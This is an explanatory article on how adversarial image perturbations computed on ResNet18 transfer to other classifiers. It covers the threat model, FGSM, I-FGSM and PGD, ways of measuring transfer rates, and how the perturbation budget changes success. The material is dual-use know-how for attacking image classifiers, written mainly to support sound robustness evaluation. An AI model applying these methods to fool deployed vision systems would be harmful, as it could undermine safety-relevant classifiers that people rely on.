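# How adversarial examples made on ResNet18 transfer to other architectures, and how the perturbation budget changes the rate

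## The attacker, the surrogate and the target

An adversarial example is an image that someone has altered slightly, usually too slightly for a person to notice, so that an image classifier gives it the wrong label. The attacker uses the internal workings of a particular neural network to calculate how each pixel should change. The altered image often fools other networks too, including networks of a different design that the attacker has never seen. Researchers call this property transferability. Because of it, a classifier can be open to attack even if its owner keeps the network secret.

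The attacker computes the alteration on one network, the surrogate, and then tries the altered images on another, the target. The surrogate here is usually ResNet18, a small and freely available image classifier. Some authors call the surrogate the "source" or "substitute" and the target the "victim".

### Classifiers, losses and gradients

An image classifier is a function that takes pixel values and returns a probability for each class on a fixed list. The class with the highest probability is its prediction. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has red, green and blue values at every pixel, so the function has 150,528 inputs. In ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs used in much of this research, the list has 1,000 classes.

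The loss measures how badly the network's prediction fits the true label. The usual choice is cross-entropy, which equals minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the true class. If that probability is 0.9, the loss is about 0.1; if it is 0.01, the loss is about 4.6. Training adjusts the network's weights to lower the loss over many images, whereas an attacker keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the pixels to raise it. Backpropagation, the algorithm that computes how the loss responds to each weight, can also compute how it responds to each pixel value. The result is the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, which contains one number per pixel value, positive where increasing the value would raise the loss and negative where decreasing it would.

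Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, used a linear model to explain why tiny changes can be enough. A linear model multiplies each of n inputs by a weight and adds up the products. If every input moves by a small amount ε in the direction of its weight's sign, the sum rises by ε × m × n, where m is the average size of a weight. The effect on the sum therefore grows with the number of inputs, even though no input moves by more than ε. Random noise of the same size has much less effect because its contributions tend to cancel. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that neural networks are close enough to linear for the same thing to happen in them.

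An untargeted attack succeeds when the network predicts any class other than the true one. A targeted attack succeeds only when the network predicts a class that the attacker chose beforehand. "Targeted" refers to this chosen class, not to the target network, and either kind of attack can be used against either network. Targeted attacks transfer poorly, so in practice only untargeted attacks are useful with a single surrogate. In *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-Box Attacks*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016) made targeted examples on one ImageNet network at a time, and a second network predicted the chosen class for at most 4% of them.

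Attacks also differ in how much access the attacker has to the network. A white-box attacker has the whole network, including its weights and gradients, while a black-box attacker has limited access or none. In *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, a review and benchmark of more than a hundred attacks, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026) divide black-box attacks into those that use the target's class scores, those that use only its predicted label, and those that use no response from the target. Only the last are transfer attacks, which are white-box towards the surrogate and black-box towards the target.

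### The threat model

A threat model states what an attacker wants, knows and can do. For transfer from ResNet18 it runs as follows:

- The attacker wants any wrong label from the target.
- The attacker has a public ResNet18, weights included, and can compute as many gradients on it as needed.
- The attacker knows the true label of each image, which the loss requires.
- The attacker does not know the target's architecture or weights.
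- The attacker cannot query the target, and so gets no feedback with which to improve an image before using it.
- The attacker can set pixel values directly, but may move each of them by no more than a fixed amount, the perturbation budget.

Published work does not always keep to these terms. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) lets a transfer attacker know the target's rough architecture and its training data, which is much more than these terms allow. Information about the target can also leak less obviously, because the tester has access to both networks. A tester who tries several step sizes and then reports whichever did best on the target has in effect queried it.

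An attacker who can query the target is stronger than one who cannot, although the literature calls both "black-box". *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (Papernot, Jha and colleagues, 2016) describes an attacker who does not know the target's structure and has no large training set, but can send it inputs and read the labels it returns. For handwritten digits, this attacker might start with ten images of each digit, have the target label them, and train a substitute network on those labels. The attacker then creates new images by shifting the old ones in directions that change the substitute's output, has the target label them, and trains the substitute again. After several rounds, the substitute approximates the target's decision boundaries, the surfaces in the space of images where the predicted label changes. An off-the-shelf ResNet18 has not been fitted to the target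 in this way, so success rates obtained with a fitted substitute, including the high ones Papernot and colleagues reported for commercial services, do not indicate what ResNet18 would achieve against the same target.

### ResNet18

ResNet18 is the smallest of five residual networks for ImageNet that He, Zhang and colleagues (2015) described in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*. Its 18 weighted layers are an initial convolution (a layer that slides a small grid of weights across the image), sixteen further convolutions in eight blocks of two, and a final layer that produces the class scores. Each block has a skip connection, which adds the block's input x to the output of its layers, F(x), so the layers only have to learn the difference between the block's input and its desired output. Skip connections were meant to make very deep networks trainable. Without them, a 34-layer network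 had a higher error than an 18-layer one. At 18 layers they barely changed the error, which was 27.88% with them and 27.94% without.

ResNet18 is attractive as a surrogate mostly because it requires little computation. Every step of an attack requires a forward and a backward pass through the surrogate for every image. A forward pass through ResNet18 takes about 1.8 billion multiply-and-add operations, against 3.8 billion for ResNet-50 and 11.3 billion for ResNet-152. The weights are also easy to get from PyTorch, a widely used software library, whose *resnet18* documentation lists them as a 44.7 MB file with 11.7 million parameters. ResNet18 is not the only common choice. Wang and colleagues use ResNet-50 by default, so their benchmark figures do not describe ResNet18 directly.

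The name "ResNet18" also doesn't identify a single network. The PyTorch weights classify 69.758% of ImageNet test images correctly, so they get about 30% wrong before any attack. Hugging Face's *resnet18.a1_in1k* has the same number of parameters but comes from a newer training recipe, and its listed test size is 288 by 288 pixels. A transfer rate from "ResNet18" is hard to reproduce without knowing which weights and image size were used.

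### What usually goes unstated

Most experiments also make several unstated assumptions that help the attacker. One is that the surrogate and the target share a set of classes. When they do not, deciding whether the target has made a mistake takes judgement. Liu and colleagues had to grade a commercial service's answers by eye because its labels differed from ImageNet's.

Another assumption is that both networks learned from similar data. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, the paper that introduced the term "adversarial examples", Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) tested this by splitting the 60,000 training images of MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, into two halves. Examples made on one small network fooled a network with different layer sizes, trained on the same half, 26.2% of the time. They fooled a network with identical layer sizes, trained on the other half, only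 5.9% of the time, while random noise of about the same strength caused 2.4% errors. Changing the data seems to have reduced transfer more than changing the architecture did. But examples made on the network with different layer sizes fooled the network trained on the same half 6.25% of the time and the one trained on the other half 5.1% of the time, so it is uncertain how much different data reduce transfer.

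In experiments, the attacker usually also knows the image size and the preprocessing. The standard preprocessing for the PyTorch weights resizes an image so that its shorter side is 256 pixels, then crops the central 224 by 224 pixels. If the target resizes an attacked image differently, the resizing blends neighbouring pixels and changes the perturbation before it reaches the network.

An attacker can also lack direct control of the pixels, for instance when the target takes its input from a camera. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, printed adversarial images, photographed them with a phone and classified the photographs. The network still misclassified a large share of them. The images had been made on that same network, so the result shows that perturbations can survive a camera, but not how many would survive both a camera and a change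 of architecture.

### The budget and the attacks

The perturbation budget, ε, is the most that any pixel value may change. The largest single change is the L∞ norm of the perturbation. The budget does not limit how many values change, and in practice nearly all of them do. Image files store each value as a whole number from 0 to 255, and software usually rescales these to the range from 0 to 1, so authors write budgets as fractions of 255.

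| Budget | Share of the full range | Where a value of 100 may end up |
|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 1.6% | 96 to 104 |
| 8/255 | 3.1% | 92 to 108 |
| 16/255 | 6.3% | 84 to 116 |

Kurakin and colleagues kept the perturbation at or below 16/255 in most of their experiments, reasoning that people see such changes as slight noise, if at all.

The budget's units are worth checking in any code. After rescaling the pixels, the PyTorch preprocessing subtracts a mean from each colour channel and divides by a standard deviation of about 0.23. An evaluator who applies a budget of 8/255 after that division changes the pixels by less than 2/255, and will report a transfer rate for a much weaker attack than the one named.

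The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, spends the whole budget in one move:

x′ = Clip( x + ε · sign(∇L(x, y)) )

Here x is the original image, y its true label, L the surrogate's loss and ∇L the gradient with respect to the pixels. The sign function reduces each gradient entry to +1 or −1, so a pixel value with a weak influence on the loss moves as far as one with a strong influence. Clip keeps the values between 0 and 255. If the loss were linear in the pixels, this step would raise the loss as much as the budget allows. In a real network the gradient changes along the way, so the initial direction may stop being the best one before a single large step ends.

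The iterative form, I-FGSM, takes smaller steps and computes the gradient afresh after each. Kurakin and colleagues called it the basic iterative method, hence its other name, BIM:

x₀ = x,  xₜ₊₁ = Clip( xₜ + α · sign(∇L(xₜ, y)) )

The step size α is the distance each pixel value moves in one update, and T is the number of steps. Clip still keeps pixel values between 0 and 255, and it now also moves any value more than ε from its original value back to the edge of the budget.

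If a pixel value starts at 100, with a budget of 8 and a step size of 5 on the 0–255 scale, it may end anywhere from 92 to 108.

| Step | Sign of the gradient | Before clipping | After clipping |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | + | 105 | 105 |
| 2 | + | 110 | 108 |
| 3 | − | 103 | 103 |

At the third step, the gradient has changed sign because the other pixels have also changed, so the value reverses direction. FGSM would have left it at 108. If the value had started at 252, the first step would have raised it to 257, and clipping would have lowered it to 255.

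Kurakin and colleagues used a step size of 1 and, for a budget of 8, ten steps, two more than a pixel needs to reach the edge of the budget. Wang and colleagues use the now common settings of a budget of 16/255, a step size of 1.6/255 and ten steps. With these settings, a pixel reaches the edge only if its gradient keeps the same sign in all ten steps. Two attacks with the same ε can therefore produce different perturbations. Larger steps within the same budget make an attack coarser, and FGSM, which takes one step of size ε, is the extreme case.

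Projected gradient descent (PGD) is I-FGSM started from a random point inside the budget. Mądry and colleagues ran it from 100,000 random starts on each of several images and found that the loss reached nearly the same value every time. They concluded that an attacker who uses only gradients is unlikely to do much better. That conclusion applies to the network that supplies the gradients. Raising the surrogate's loss as far as possible may not be the best way to fool a different network. Papers use the name loosely, so an attack published as "PGD" may not have a random start.

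None of these methods guarantees a wrong label, even on the surrogate. Kurakin and colleagues still call every output an adversarial image, but Gu, Jia and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey on Transferability of Adversarial Examples Across Deep Neural Networks*, define transfer only for images that have already fooled the surrogate. The number of successes counted therefore depends on the definition.

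### From handwritten digits to ImageNet

Szegedy and colleagues discovered transfer in 2013 while looking for the smallest perturbation that would fool a given network. Such a perturbation only just crosses the surrogate's decision boundary, which helps to explain why their transfer rates were often low. When they increased the typical change in the split-MNIST test from 0.06 to 0.1, on a scale from 0 to 1, one rate rose from 26.2% to 98% and the other from 5.9% to 43%. Random noise of the larger size caused under 3% errors.

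A year later, Goodfellow and colleagues made such examples quick to compute and proposed an explanation for transfer. They found wrong predictions across a wide, continuous range along the direction that FGSM picks, rather than in the small isolated pockets others had imagined. A second network whose gradient points even partly the same way should therefore fail too. When a deep network and a much simpler linear classifier both misclassified an image, the linear classifier gave the same wrong label as the deep network 84.6% of the time. Goodfellow and colleagues took this as a sign that networks trained on the same task learn similar weights.

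Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016), in *Transferability in Machine Learning*, then showed that transfer does not require neural networks. They tested examples made on one classifier against others, including neural networks and decision trees, all for MNIST digits. Decision trees misclassified between 47% and 89% of the examples made on other models. The neural network was the most robust, misclassifying 1% to 38%. The FGSM budget was 0.25 on the 0–1 scale, or about 64/255. Black-and-white digits remain legible after such a change, but it is four times the largest budget commonly used for photographs.

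Liu and colleagues extended the study of transfer to ImageNet, using five networks and 100 images that all five classified correctly. The smallest residual network was ResNet-50. Untargeted examples made on a single surrogate fooled each of the other networks between 61% and 95% of the time. The gradients of different networks were at angles close to 90 degrees, which Liu and colleagues took as evidence against Goodfellow's explanation, at least for networks of this size. The networks' decision boundaries, however, aligned well.

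Liu and colleagues got their high transfer rates with large perturbations. The root-mean-square change averaged about 23 on the 0–255 scale. The largest change in an image is always at least as large as its root-mean-square change, so these images typically went well beyond a budget of 16/255. When they kept the root-mean-square change below 2, the examples still fooled the surrogate but transferred poorly.

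## Measuring a transfer rate correctly

Some researchers, such as Liu and colleagues, attack only images that every network classifies correctly. Others attack a random sample, including images that the target network already misclassifies, and also call the result the "attack success rate". The two rates can differ by tens of percentage points even when the attacks are equally effective. Evaluators can avoid this confusion by recording how the source and target networks label every image before and after the attack.

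### The procedure

For one surrogate and one target, the measurement goes as follows.

1. Write down the exact weights and preprocessing of both networks, and the attack's budget, step size and number of steps. Fix all of these before looking at any result from the target.
2. Draw images at random from labelled images outside both networks' training data.
3. Resize and crop each image to the size that ResNet18 takes, and save it with whole-number pixel values. This is the clean image, x.
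4. Run both networks on the clean images and record every predicted label.
5. Make an adversarial example, x′, from each clean image on ResNet18.
6. Save the examples in the same way, as ordinary 8-bit images. Load them again and check that no value has moved by more than the budget.
7. Run both networks on the reloaded images and record the labels.
8. Add random noise of the same budget to the clean images, and run the target on those too.
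9. Count the errors.

The check in step 4 also catches mistakes in the set-up. With 500 random ImageNet images, the PyTorch ResNet18 should come within about four points of its listed accuracy of 69.8%. A much lower figure often means the preprocessing is wrong. According to PyTorch's *Models and pre-trained weights*, the right preprocessing differs between networks, and sometimes between two sets of weights for the same network. Another possible cause is leaving the network in training mode, in which some layers compute their outputs differently.

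### Three rates from one test

For each image, the evaluator now knows whether each network labelled it correctly before the attack and whether each did so afterwards. These results are enough to calculate three different rates. Below, y is the true label, and surrogate(x) and target(x) are the classes the two networks predict for image x.

Error rate under attack = (images with target(x′) ≠ y) / (all images)

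Source-filtered transfer rate = (images with surrogate(x′) ≠ y and target(x′) ≠ y) / (images with surrogate(x′) ≠ y)

Clean-corrected rate = (images with target(x) = y and target(x′) ≠ y) / (images with target(x) = y)

The error rate under attack includes the clean error, which is the share of unaltered images that the target gets wrong. The source-filtered rate leaves out examples that failed to fool the surrogate, but it can still include images that the target got wrong before the attack. The clean-corrected rate includes only images that the target got right before the attack and wrong after it.

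The choice of transfer rate can change which target looks most vulnerable. Suppose an evaluator attacks 100 images and 60 of the resulting examples fool ResNet18. The table gives invented results for three targets, assuming that images misclassified before the attack are still misclassified after it.

| | Target A | Target B | Target C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong before the attack | 40 | 25 | 10 |
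| Wrong after the attack | 50 | 46 | 40 |
| Wrong after the attack, among the 60 that fooled ResNet18 | 33 | 36 | 30 |
| Error rate under attack | 50% | 46% | 40% |
| Source-filtered transfer rate | 55% | 60% | 50% |
| Clean-corrected rate | 17% | 28% | 33% |

A different target ranks highest on each rate. Target A ranks highest on the first only because it misclassified so many clean images. The three rates are equal if the target classifies every clean image correctly and every adversarial example fools the surrogate.

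Readers often can't tell from the formula alone which rate a paper reports, so they also have to check how the researchers chose the images. In their benchmark, Wang and colleagues divide the target's errors by the number of adversarial examples, which gives the error rate under attack. *Towards Good Practices in Evaluating Transfer Adversarial Attacks* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) uses the same formula, but only on 5,000 images that all four of its networks classify correctly, so its figures are clean-corrected.

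Most researchers seem to intend the clean-corrected rate. Suya, Suri and colleagues (2023) surveyed 164 black-box attacks in *SoK* and found that the evaluations implicitly assume correctly labelled images. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) wrote in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* that they were typically interested only in errors on images whose clean version the network classified correctly. *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (2026) includes this condition in its formula so that detectors with different accuracy on unaltered images can be compared.

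A clean-corrected rate can still be low either because the example doesn't suit the target or because the target resists every attack of that size. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, separate these causes by dividing the transfer rate by the success rate of the same attack made directly on the target. In one test, examples from a ResNet-50 trained to resist attacks fooled a similarly trained ConvNeXt, a newer convolutional network, on 1.4% of images. An attack made directly on the ConvNeXt succeeded on 14.2%, so the transferred examples were about a tenth as effective.

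### A worked example

Lin and Long (2025) give figures for ResNet18 itself in *The strength of Nesterov's accelerated gradient in boosting transferability*. They compared their new attack with older ones, including PGD, on twelve networks from torchvision, PyTorch's image library. Each network served in turn as the surrogate, with the other eleven as targets. They drew 500 random images from ImageNet's validation set, the labelled images normally used for testing, and ran the attacks for 20 steps within a budget of 4/255.

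The paper defines attack success rate as the percentage of adversarial examples that the target misclassifies. It mentions no check that the target classified the original images correctly, and the results suggest that there was none. The lowest of the 132 PGD rates between different networks is 28.2%. SqueezeNet, a very small network, misclassified between 45.2% and 52.6% of the examples from each of the eleven surrogates. PyTorch lists SqueezeNet 1.1 at 58.178% accuracy, so it gets about 41.8% of unaltered images wrong. Most of its errors in the test were therefore probably unrelated to the attack.

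The clean-corrected rate can be estimated from the published figures. Let E be the error rate under attack, c the clean error and R the clean-corrected rate. If every image that was already wrong stays wrong, the errors under attack consist of the old errors plus a share R of the remaining images:

E = c + (1 − c) · R,  so  R = (E − c) / (1 − c)

SqueezeNet's published rate of 51.6% on 500 images is 258 errors. About 209 of these would have occurred without an attack, which leaves 49 new errors among the 291 images it would normally get right, or 17%. For ResNet-34, the same calculation gives 99 new errors among 367 images, or 27%. SqueezeNet has the higher published rate, but ResNet-34 appears to be more vulnerable.

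The next table applies the correction to all eleven targets of Lin and Long's PGD attack on ResNet18. The last column is an estimate because the clean errors come from PyTorch's list, not from the 500 test images.

| Target | Published rate | Clean error | Estimated clean-corrected rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| SqueezeNet 1.1 | 51.6% | 41.8% | 17% |
| ShuffleNet-v2 (0.5×) | 48.6% | 39.4% | 15% |
| VGG-11 | 47.6% | 31.0% | 24% |
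| ResNet-34 | 46.4% | 26.7% | 27% |
| MNASNet (0.5) | 43.0% | 32.3% | 16% |
| ResNet-50 | 41.2% | 23.9% or 19.1% | 23% or 27% |
| MobileNet-v3-small | 40.4% | 32.3% | 12% |
| Inception-v3 | 38.4% | 22.7% | 20% |
| GoogLeNet | 38.2% | 30.2% | 11% |
| ResNet-101 | 35.6% | 22.6% or 18.1% | 17% or 21% |
| EfficientNet-b0 | 33.6% | 22.3% | 15% |

ResNet-50 and ResNet-101 have two values each because torchvision offers an older and a newer set of weights for them, and Lin and Long do not name the set they used.

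The source-filtered rate would not have revealed the problem. PGD fooled ResNet18 on 499 of the 500 images (99.8%), so leaving out the one failure changes SqueezeNet's rate by about a tenth of a point at most. The filter would have a larger effect if it also required ResNet18 to have classified the image correctly before the attack, because that would remove about 150 images, many of which other networks probably misclassify too.

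The assumption that misclassified images stay misclassified makes the estimates slightly too low. A perturbation designed for ResNet18 may change another network's wrong label to the right one. If that happened to 5% of the images SqueezeNet already misclassified, its clean-corrected rate would rise to about 20%. ResNet-34 has fewer such images, so its rate would rise less, to about 29%.

Clean error can also make transfer look asymmetric. Examples made on ResNet-101 fooled ResNet18 at a published rate of 44.6%, against 35.6% in the other direction. Most or all of that nine-point gap arises because ResNet18 gets more unaltered images wrong. The corrected rate is about 21% for attacks on ResNet18. For attacks on ResNet-101, it is about 17% with the older weights and 21% with the newer ones. The remaining gap is at most four points, which is weak evidence that larger networks make better surrogates.

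The inflation equals c × (1 − R), so it is largest when few examples transfer. Lin and Long's attack, Diff-AdaNAG, which combines a different update rule with an image-generating model, has a published rate of 79.4% from ResNet18 to ResNet-34. Correcting this rate lowers it by seven points, to about 72%, whereas PGD's rate falls by almost twenty points. Diff-AdaNAG's rate is 1.7 times PGD's before the correction and 2.7 times after it, so leaving the clean error in can understate the difference between two attacks.

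### Sampling error

A rate from 500 images would come out differently on another 500. The usual 95% margin for a rate p measured on n images is 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), which gives these values:

| Images counted | Margin at a rate of 20% | Margin at a rate of 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | ±3.5 points | ±4.4 points |
| 1,000 | ±2.5 points | ±3.1 points |
| 5,000 | ±1.1 points | ±1.4 points |

For a clean-corrected rate, n is the number of images that the target classified correctly before the attack. With SqueezeNet as the target, n is only about 291 for 500 random images, so the margin of error at a 20% transfer rate grows to ±4.6 points.

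The estimates for Lin and Long's targets are even less certain, because the clean error on their 500 images may differ from the listed clean error. The margin is about ±6 points for ResNet-34 and ±7.5 for SqueezeNet. If the errors in the two estimates were independent, the margin on the difference would be nearly ±10 points, about as large as ResNet-34's lead. Since both networks received examples made from the same images, the errors probably cancel in part, making the lead somewhat more certain than that margin suggests. The remaining four-point difference between the two transfer directions for ResNet18 and ResNet-101 is well within the margin.

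An evaluator who has the labels for each image can compare two targets more precisely by counting the images on which they disagree. Suppose 43 of 500 examples fool only VGG-11 and 37 fool only ResNet-34. The difference is 6 images, or 1.2 points, with a standard error of roughly √80 / 500, or 1.8 points. That difference is too small to show which target is more vulnerable, however many images fooled both.

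These margins cover only the chance involved in drawing images. They do not cover a change of weights, preprocessing or attack settings.

### Which images to use

Images differ greatly in how easily attacks on them transfer. Ozbulak, Anzaku and colleagues (2021), in *Selection of Source Images Heavily Influences the Effectiveness of Adversarial Attacks*, attacked all 19,025 ImageNet validation images that seven networks classified correctly. They tested each adversarial example on the six other networks, giving 42 pairings of surrogate and target. No attack transferred for 3,445 images, while attacks on 1,213 images transferred in more than 25 pairings.

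The target's class probabilities on the clean image help predict whether an adversarial example will transfer. Ozbulak and colleagues divided the second-highest probability by the highest, so a value near 1 means that the network was close to choosing another class. They tested transfer between two vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches. PGD examples transferred 27.5% of the time on average for the tenth of images with the lowest ratios, 72.8% for the tenth with the highest, and 44.7% for all images. The choice of images can therefore change a transfer rate more than many changes of attack do.

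Random selection protects against most of this. Ozbulak and colleagues also drew 1,000 images at random 10,000 times and found transfer rates from 38.7% to 51.2%. Ordinary sampling error would produce about the same spread. The standard error for 1,000 images at these rates is about 1.6 points, and the extremes of 10,000 draws should lie nearly four standard errors from the average, which gives a range of roughly 39% to 51%. The paper presents the spread as a sign that random samples can mislead, but about 95% of single draws should fall within three points of the average.

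Requiring every network to classify an image correctly probably selects images that are easier than average to classify, and so harder to attack. Ozbulak and colleagues' seven networks included AlexNet and SqueezeNet, both below 60% accuracy, and only 38% of the validation images met this requirement. Adding one weak network to a study can therefore lower the transfer rate between all the others. An evaluator can instead keep a random sample and calculate each target's clean-corrected rate on the images that target classifies correctly. The rates then describe slightly different sets of images, but they do not depend on which other networks are in the study. For a single pair such as ResNet18 and ResNet-34, an evaluator can easily report the rates from both methods.

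None of the three rates measures how serious the errors are. Ozbulak and colleagues noticed that models gave many adversarial examples a label close in meaning to the true one, such as another breed of dog. ImageNet scoring counts such an error the same as mistaking a dog for a vehicle.

### Image files, weights and sizes

Wang and colleagues point out that several studies test adversarial examples as the floating-point numbers the attack produces, although a real attacker usually has to deliver an image file. They recommend saving the examples as image files before testing them. Saving rounds each pixel value to a whole number, which matters most at small budgets. In Lin and Long's setting, each attack step moves a pixel value by a fifth of a level on the 0–255 scale, so most values end up between whole numbers. Rounding then shifts them by up to half a level, which is an eighth of the budget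 of 4 but would be only a thirty-second of a budget of 16.

Rounding pixel values cannot push the perturbation over the budget if the clean image has whole-number values and the budget is a whole number of levels. This is why the procedure saves the clean image after resizing and before the attack. Software that drops the fraction instead of rounding makes the image slightly darker and can change values by almost a full level.

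Wang and colleagues accept either PNG or JPEG files, but JPEG compression discards fine detail and may remove part of the perturbation, while PNG keeps every pixel value. Wang, Zheng and colleagues include JPEG compression among the defences they attack. A rate measured on JPEG files therefore combines transfer with resistance to compression, so an evaluator who wants to measure transfer alone should use PNG.

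A model's pretrained weights can change even when the code does not. Wang and colleagues warn that torchvision's newer ResNet weights come from training with stronger data augmentation, meaning more varied alterations of the training images, and are more robust. They recommend testing on these weights by choosing the library's "DEFAULT" setting. This makes the test more current but harder to repeat because, according to PyTorch, the default weights may change between versions. Naming the set, for example IMAGENET1K_V2, avoids the problem. The two sets for ResNet-50 have accuracies of 76.1% and 80.9%. Torchvision lists only one set for ResNet18, the surrogate here, so the uncertainty is about which weights the target models use.

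Image size can also distort the measured rate when the networks expect different inputs. Zhao and colleagues use images of 299 by 299 pixels for Inception-v3 and 224 by 224 for their other networks. An example made on ResNet18 must either be enlarged for Inception-v3, which blurs the perturbation, or be used at the smaller size, which can raise the network's clean error. The Inception-v3 estimate in the table above is therefore doubtful, because the network's listed accuracy may not apply to the images Lin and Long used.

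Preprocessing can also damage a perturbation when both networks take 224 by 224 pixel images. If the evaluator loads a saved example and applies the standard resize and crop a second time, the target receives a resampled perturbation with its edges missing. Running the clean images through the same steps keeps the comparison fair, but the evaluator has to skip the second resize to test the example that the attack produced.

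### Comparing one attack with another

Researchers often measure transfer to show that a new attack beats an old one, but the comparison can be unfair even when both rates are correct. Wang and colleagues advise against ranking attacks of different kinds directly, because an attacker can often combine them. For example, an attack that changes how the gradient accumulates can also use randomly altered copies of the image.

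Zhao and colleagues found that papers often compare a new attack combined with an old one against the old one alone. This shows that the new attack adds something, but not that it is better. Comparisons can also be misleading when attacks use unequal amounts of computation. When they gave five attacks that alter the input image the same number of copies, the oldest transferred best and the newest transferred very poorly. They also recommend plotting the transfer rate against the number of iterations, since a comparison at a single iteration count may favour whichever attack happens to peak there.

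Wang and colleagues ask researchers to also report how much computation an attack uses. Suya and colleagues argue for comparing attacks by running time, because a real attacker has limited time and no reason to care about the number of iterations. Comparing by time would favour a fast surrogate such as ResNet18 only if the extra steps it allows improve transfer.

### A control with random noise

A target may misclassify an attacked image because the perturbation exploits a weakness it shares with the surrogate, or because the perturbation has degraded the image. Wang, Zheng and colleagues argue that the common budget of 16/255 allows too much degradation, and they prefer 4/255 for untargeted attacks. On 500 images that all the networks classified correctly, the best attack they tested from an ordinary ResNet-50 fooled the other networks 71.9% of the time at 16/255 and 14.3% at 4/255.

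That drop does not show that the larger budget mostly caused general damage, because a perturbation that exploits a shared weakness would also do less harm at a quarter of the size. Random noise is a more direct test because it damages the image without using the surrogate's gradient.

The simplest control moves each pixel value up or down at random by the full budget. FGSM changes the pixels by the same amount, so the two differ only in the pattern of signs. Noise drawn uniformly between −ε and +ε is a weaker control, since its root-mean-square size is about 58% of the budget. The evaluator calculates the clean-corrected rate for the noisy images and reports it beside the rate for the attack. If noise changes 3% of the labels and the attack changes 27%, general damage to the images explains little of the attack's transfer rate.

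At large budgets, noise alone can cause many misclassifications. Ozbulak and colleagues started with images that all seven of their networks classified correctly, then applied uniform noise, Gaussian noise and contrast changes, allowing changes of up to about 38/255. At least one of these distortions made at least one network misclassify 49% of the images. The rate for a single target under one kind of noise would be lower. Adversarial examples made from the misclassified images also transferred far more often than those made from the rest.

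## How the perturbation budget changes the transfer rate

A larger budget usually makes more examples transfer. *Transfer Attacks Revisited* (2022), a study of attacks in real computer-vision settings, calls this a general belief in the field. The size of the effect depends on how close the target is to misclassifying each image and how well the surrogate's gradient suits the target.

### A linear estimate

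A classifier gives each class a score before it converts the scores to probabilities. The target's margin on an image is the true class's score minus the highest score of any other class. The target is right while the margin is positive and wrong once it is negative. Let m be the margin on the clean image and g the gradient of the margin with respect to the pixel values, on a scale from 0 to 1. For a small perturbation δ,

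margin(x + δ) ≈ m + Σ gᵢδᵢ

FGSM sets every δᵢ to +ε or −ε, following the sign of the surrogate's gradient. Where that sign suits the target, the change lowers the target's margin by ε|gᵢ|. Where it does not, the change raises the margin by the same amount. Adding these up gives

margin(x′) ≈ m − ε · A · ‖g‖₁

‖g‖₁ is the L1 norm of g, the sum of the absolute values of its entries. A is the weighted sign agreement, which is the share of that sum from pixels that the surrogate's perturbation moves in the direction that pushes the target toward an error, minus the share from pixels it moves in the opposite direction. A is 1 if every change pushes the target toward an error, 0 if the changes cancel out, and negative if their net effect is to push it away from one. When A is positive, the target fails once ε exceeds m / (A · ‖g‖₁).

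Suppose the margin is 4 and the L1 norm is 1,000. With full agreement, the target fails at ε = 0.004, or about 1/255, which is roughly what an attacker with access to the target itself would need. With an agreement of 0.1, the attacker needs ε = 0.04, or about 10/255. At that agreement, a budget of 8/255 lowers the margin by 3.1, so the target is still correct, while 16/255 lowers it by 6.3 and causes an error.

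An agreement of 0.1 means that 55% of the weighted changes help the attacker and 45% work against it. Random noise typically does much worse. If all 150,528 entries of g were the same size, random signs would give an average agreement of 0, with a standard deviation of 0.0026. Noise with an agreement one standard deviation above average would lower the margin by 0.16 at a budget of 16/255. The entries of real gradients vary in size, which makes the standard deviation larger, but the calculation shows why noise causes far fewer errors than an attack of the same size.

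Liu and colleagues found that the gradients of different networks are almost perpendicular. If all gradient entries have the same magnitude, an agreement of 0.1 corresponds to an angle of about 84 degrees. Adversarial examples can still transfer between networks whose gradients are that far apart if the perturbation budget is large enough, and Liu and colleagues used large budgets.

The budget needed varies from image to image, even for one pair of networks. These examples keep the L1 norm at 1,000:

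| Margin | Agreement | Budget needed | Target at 4/255 | Target at 8/255 | Target at 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 1.0/255 | wrong | wrong | wrong |
| 4 | 0.2 | 5.1/255 | right | wrong | wrong |
| 2 | 0.1 | 5.1/255 | right | wrong | wrong |
| 4 | 0.1 | 10.2/255 | right | right | wrong |
| 8 | 0.1 | 20.4/255 | right | right | right |
| 4 | 0.05 | 20.4/255 | right | right | right |

Under this estimate, the clean-corrected rate at a given budget is the share of images that need less than that budget to fail. The rate can only rise with ε, and it rises fastest where many images are close to failing. It may level off below 100%, because an image with zero or negative agreement never fails.

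### Where the estimate breaks down

The gradient g describes the target only near the clean image. As ε grows, the target's gradient changes, and a pixel change that lowered the margin at first may later raise it. Pixels that are already black or white can move in only one direction. A class other than the original runner-up may also overtake the true class, and then the target fails at a smaller ε than the estimate predicts.

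The budget's effect is easiest to see when an attacker tests the examples on the network that produced them. In *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, Kurakin and colleagues attacked an ordinary Inception v3, a convolutional network for ImageNet, at four budgets. The table gives the network's error rate, which includes a clean error of about 22%.

| Attack | ε = 2/255 | ε = 4/255 | ε = 8/255 | ε = 16/255 |
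|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step towards the least likely class | 69.2% | 72.8% | 72.8% | 70.5% |
| I-FGSM | 68.6% | 71.9% | 73.6% | 74.1% |
| Many steps towards the least likely class | 76.7% | 94.5% | 98.2% | 99.3% |

The one-step attack is slightly less effective at 16/255 than at 8/255, although the linear estimate predicts more damage from a larger step. For FGSM, Kurakin and colleagues report that error rates stayed between about 63% and 69% as the budget rose sixteenfold, from 2/255 to 32/255.

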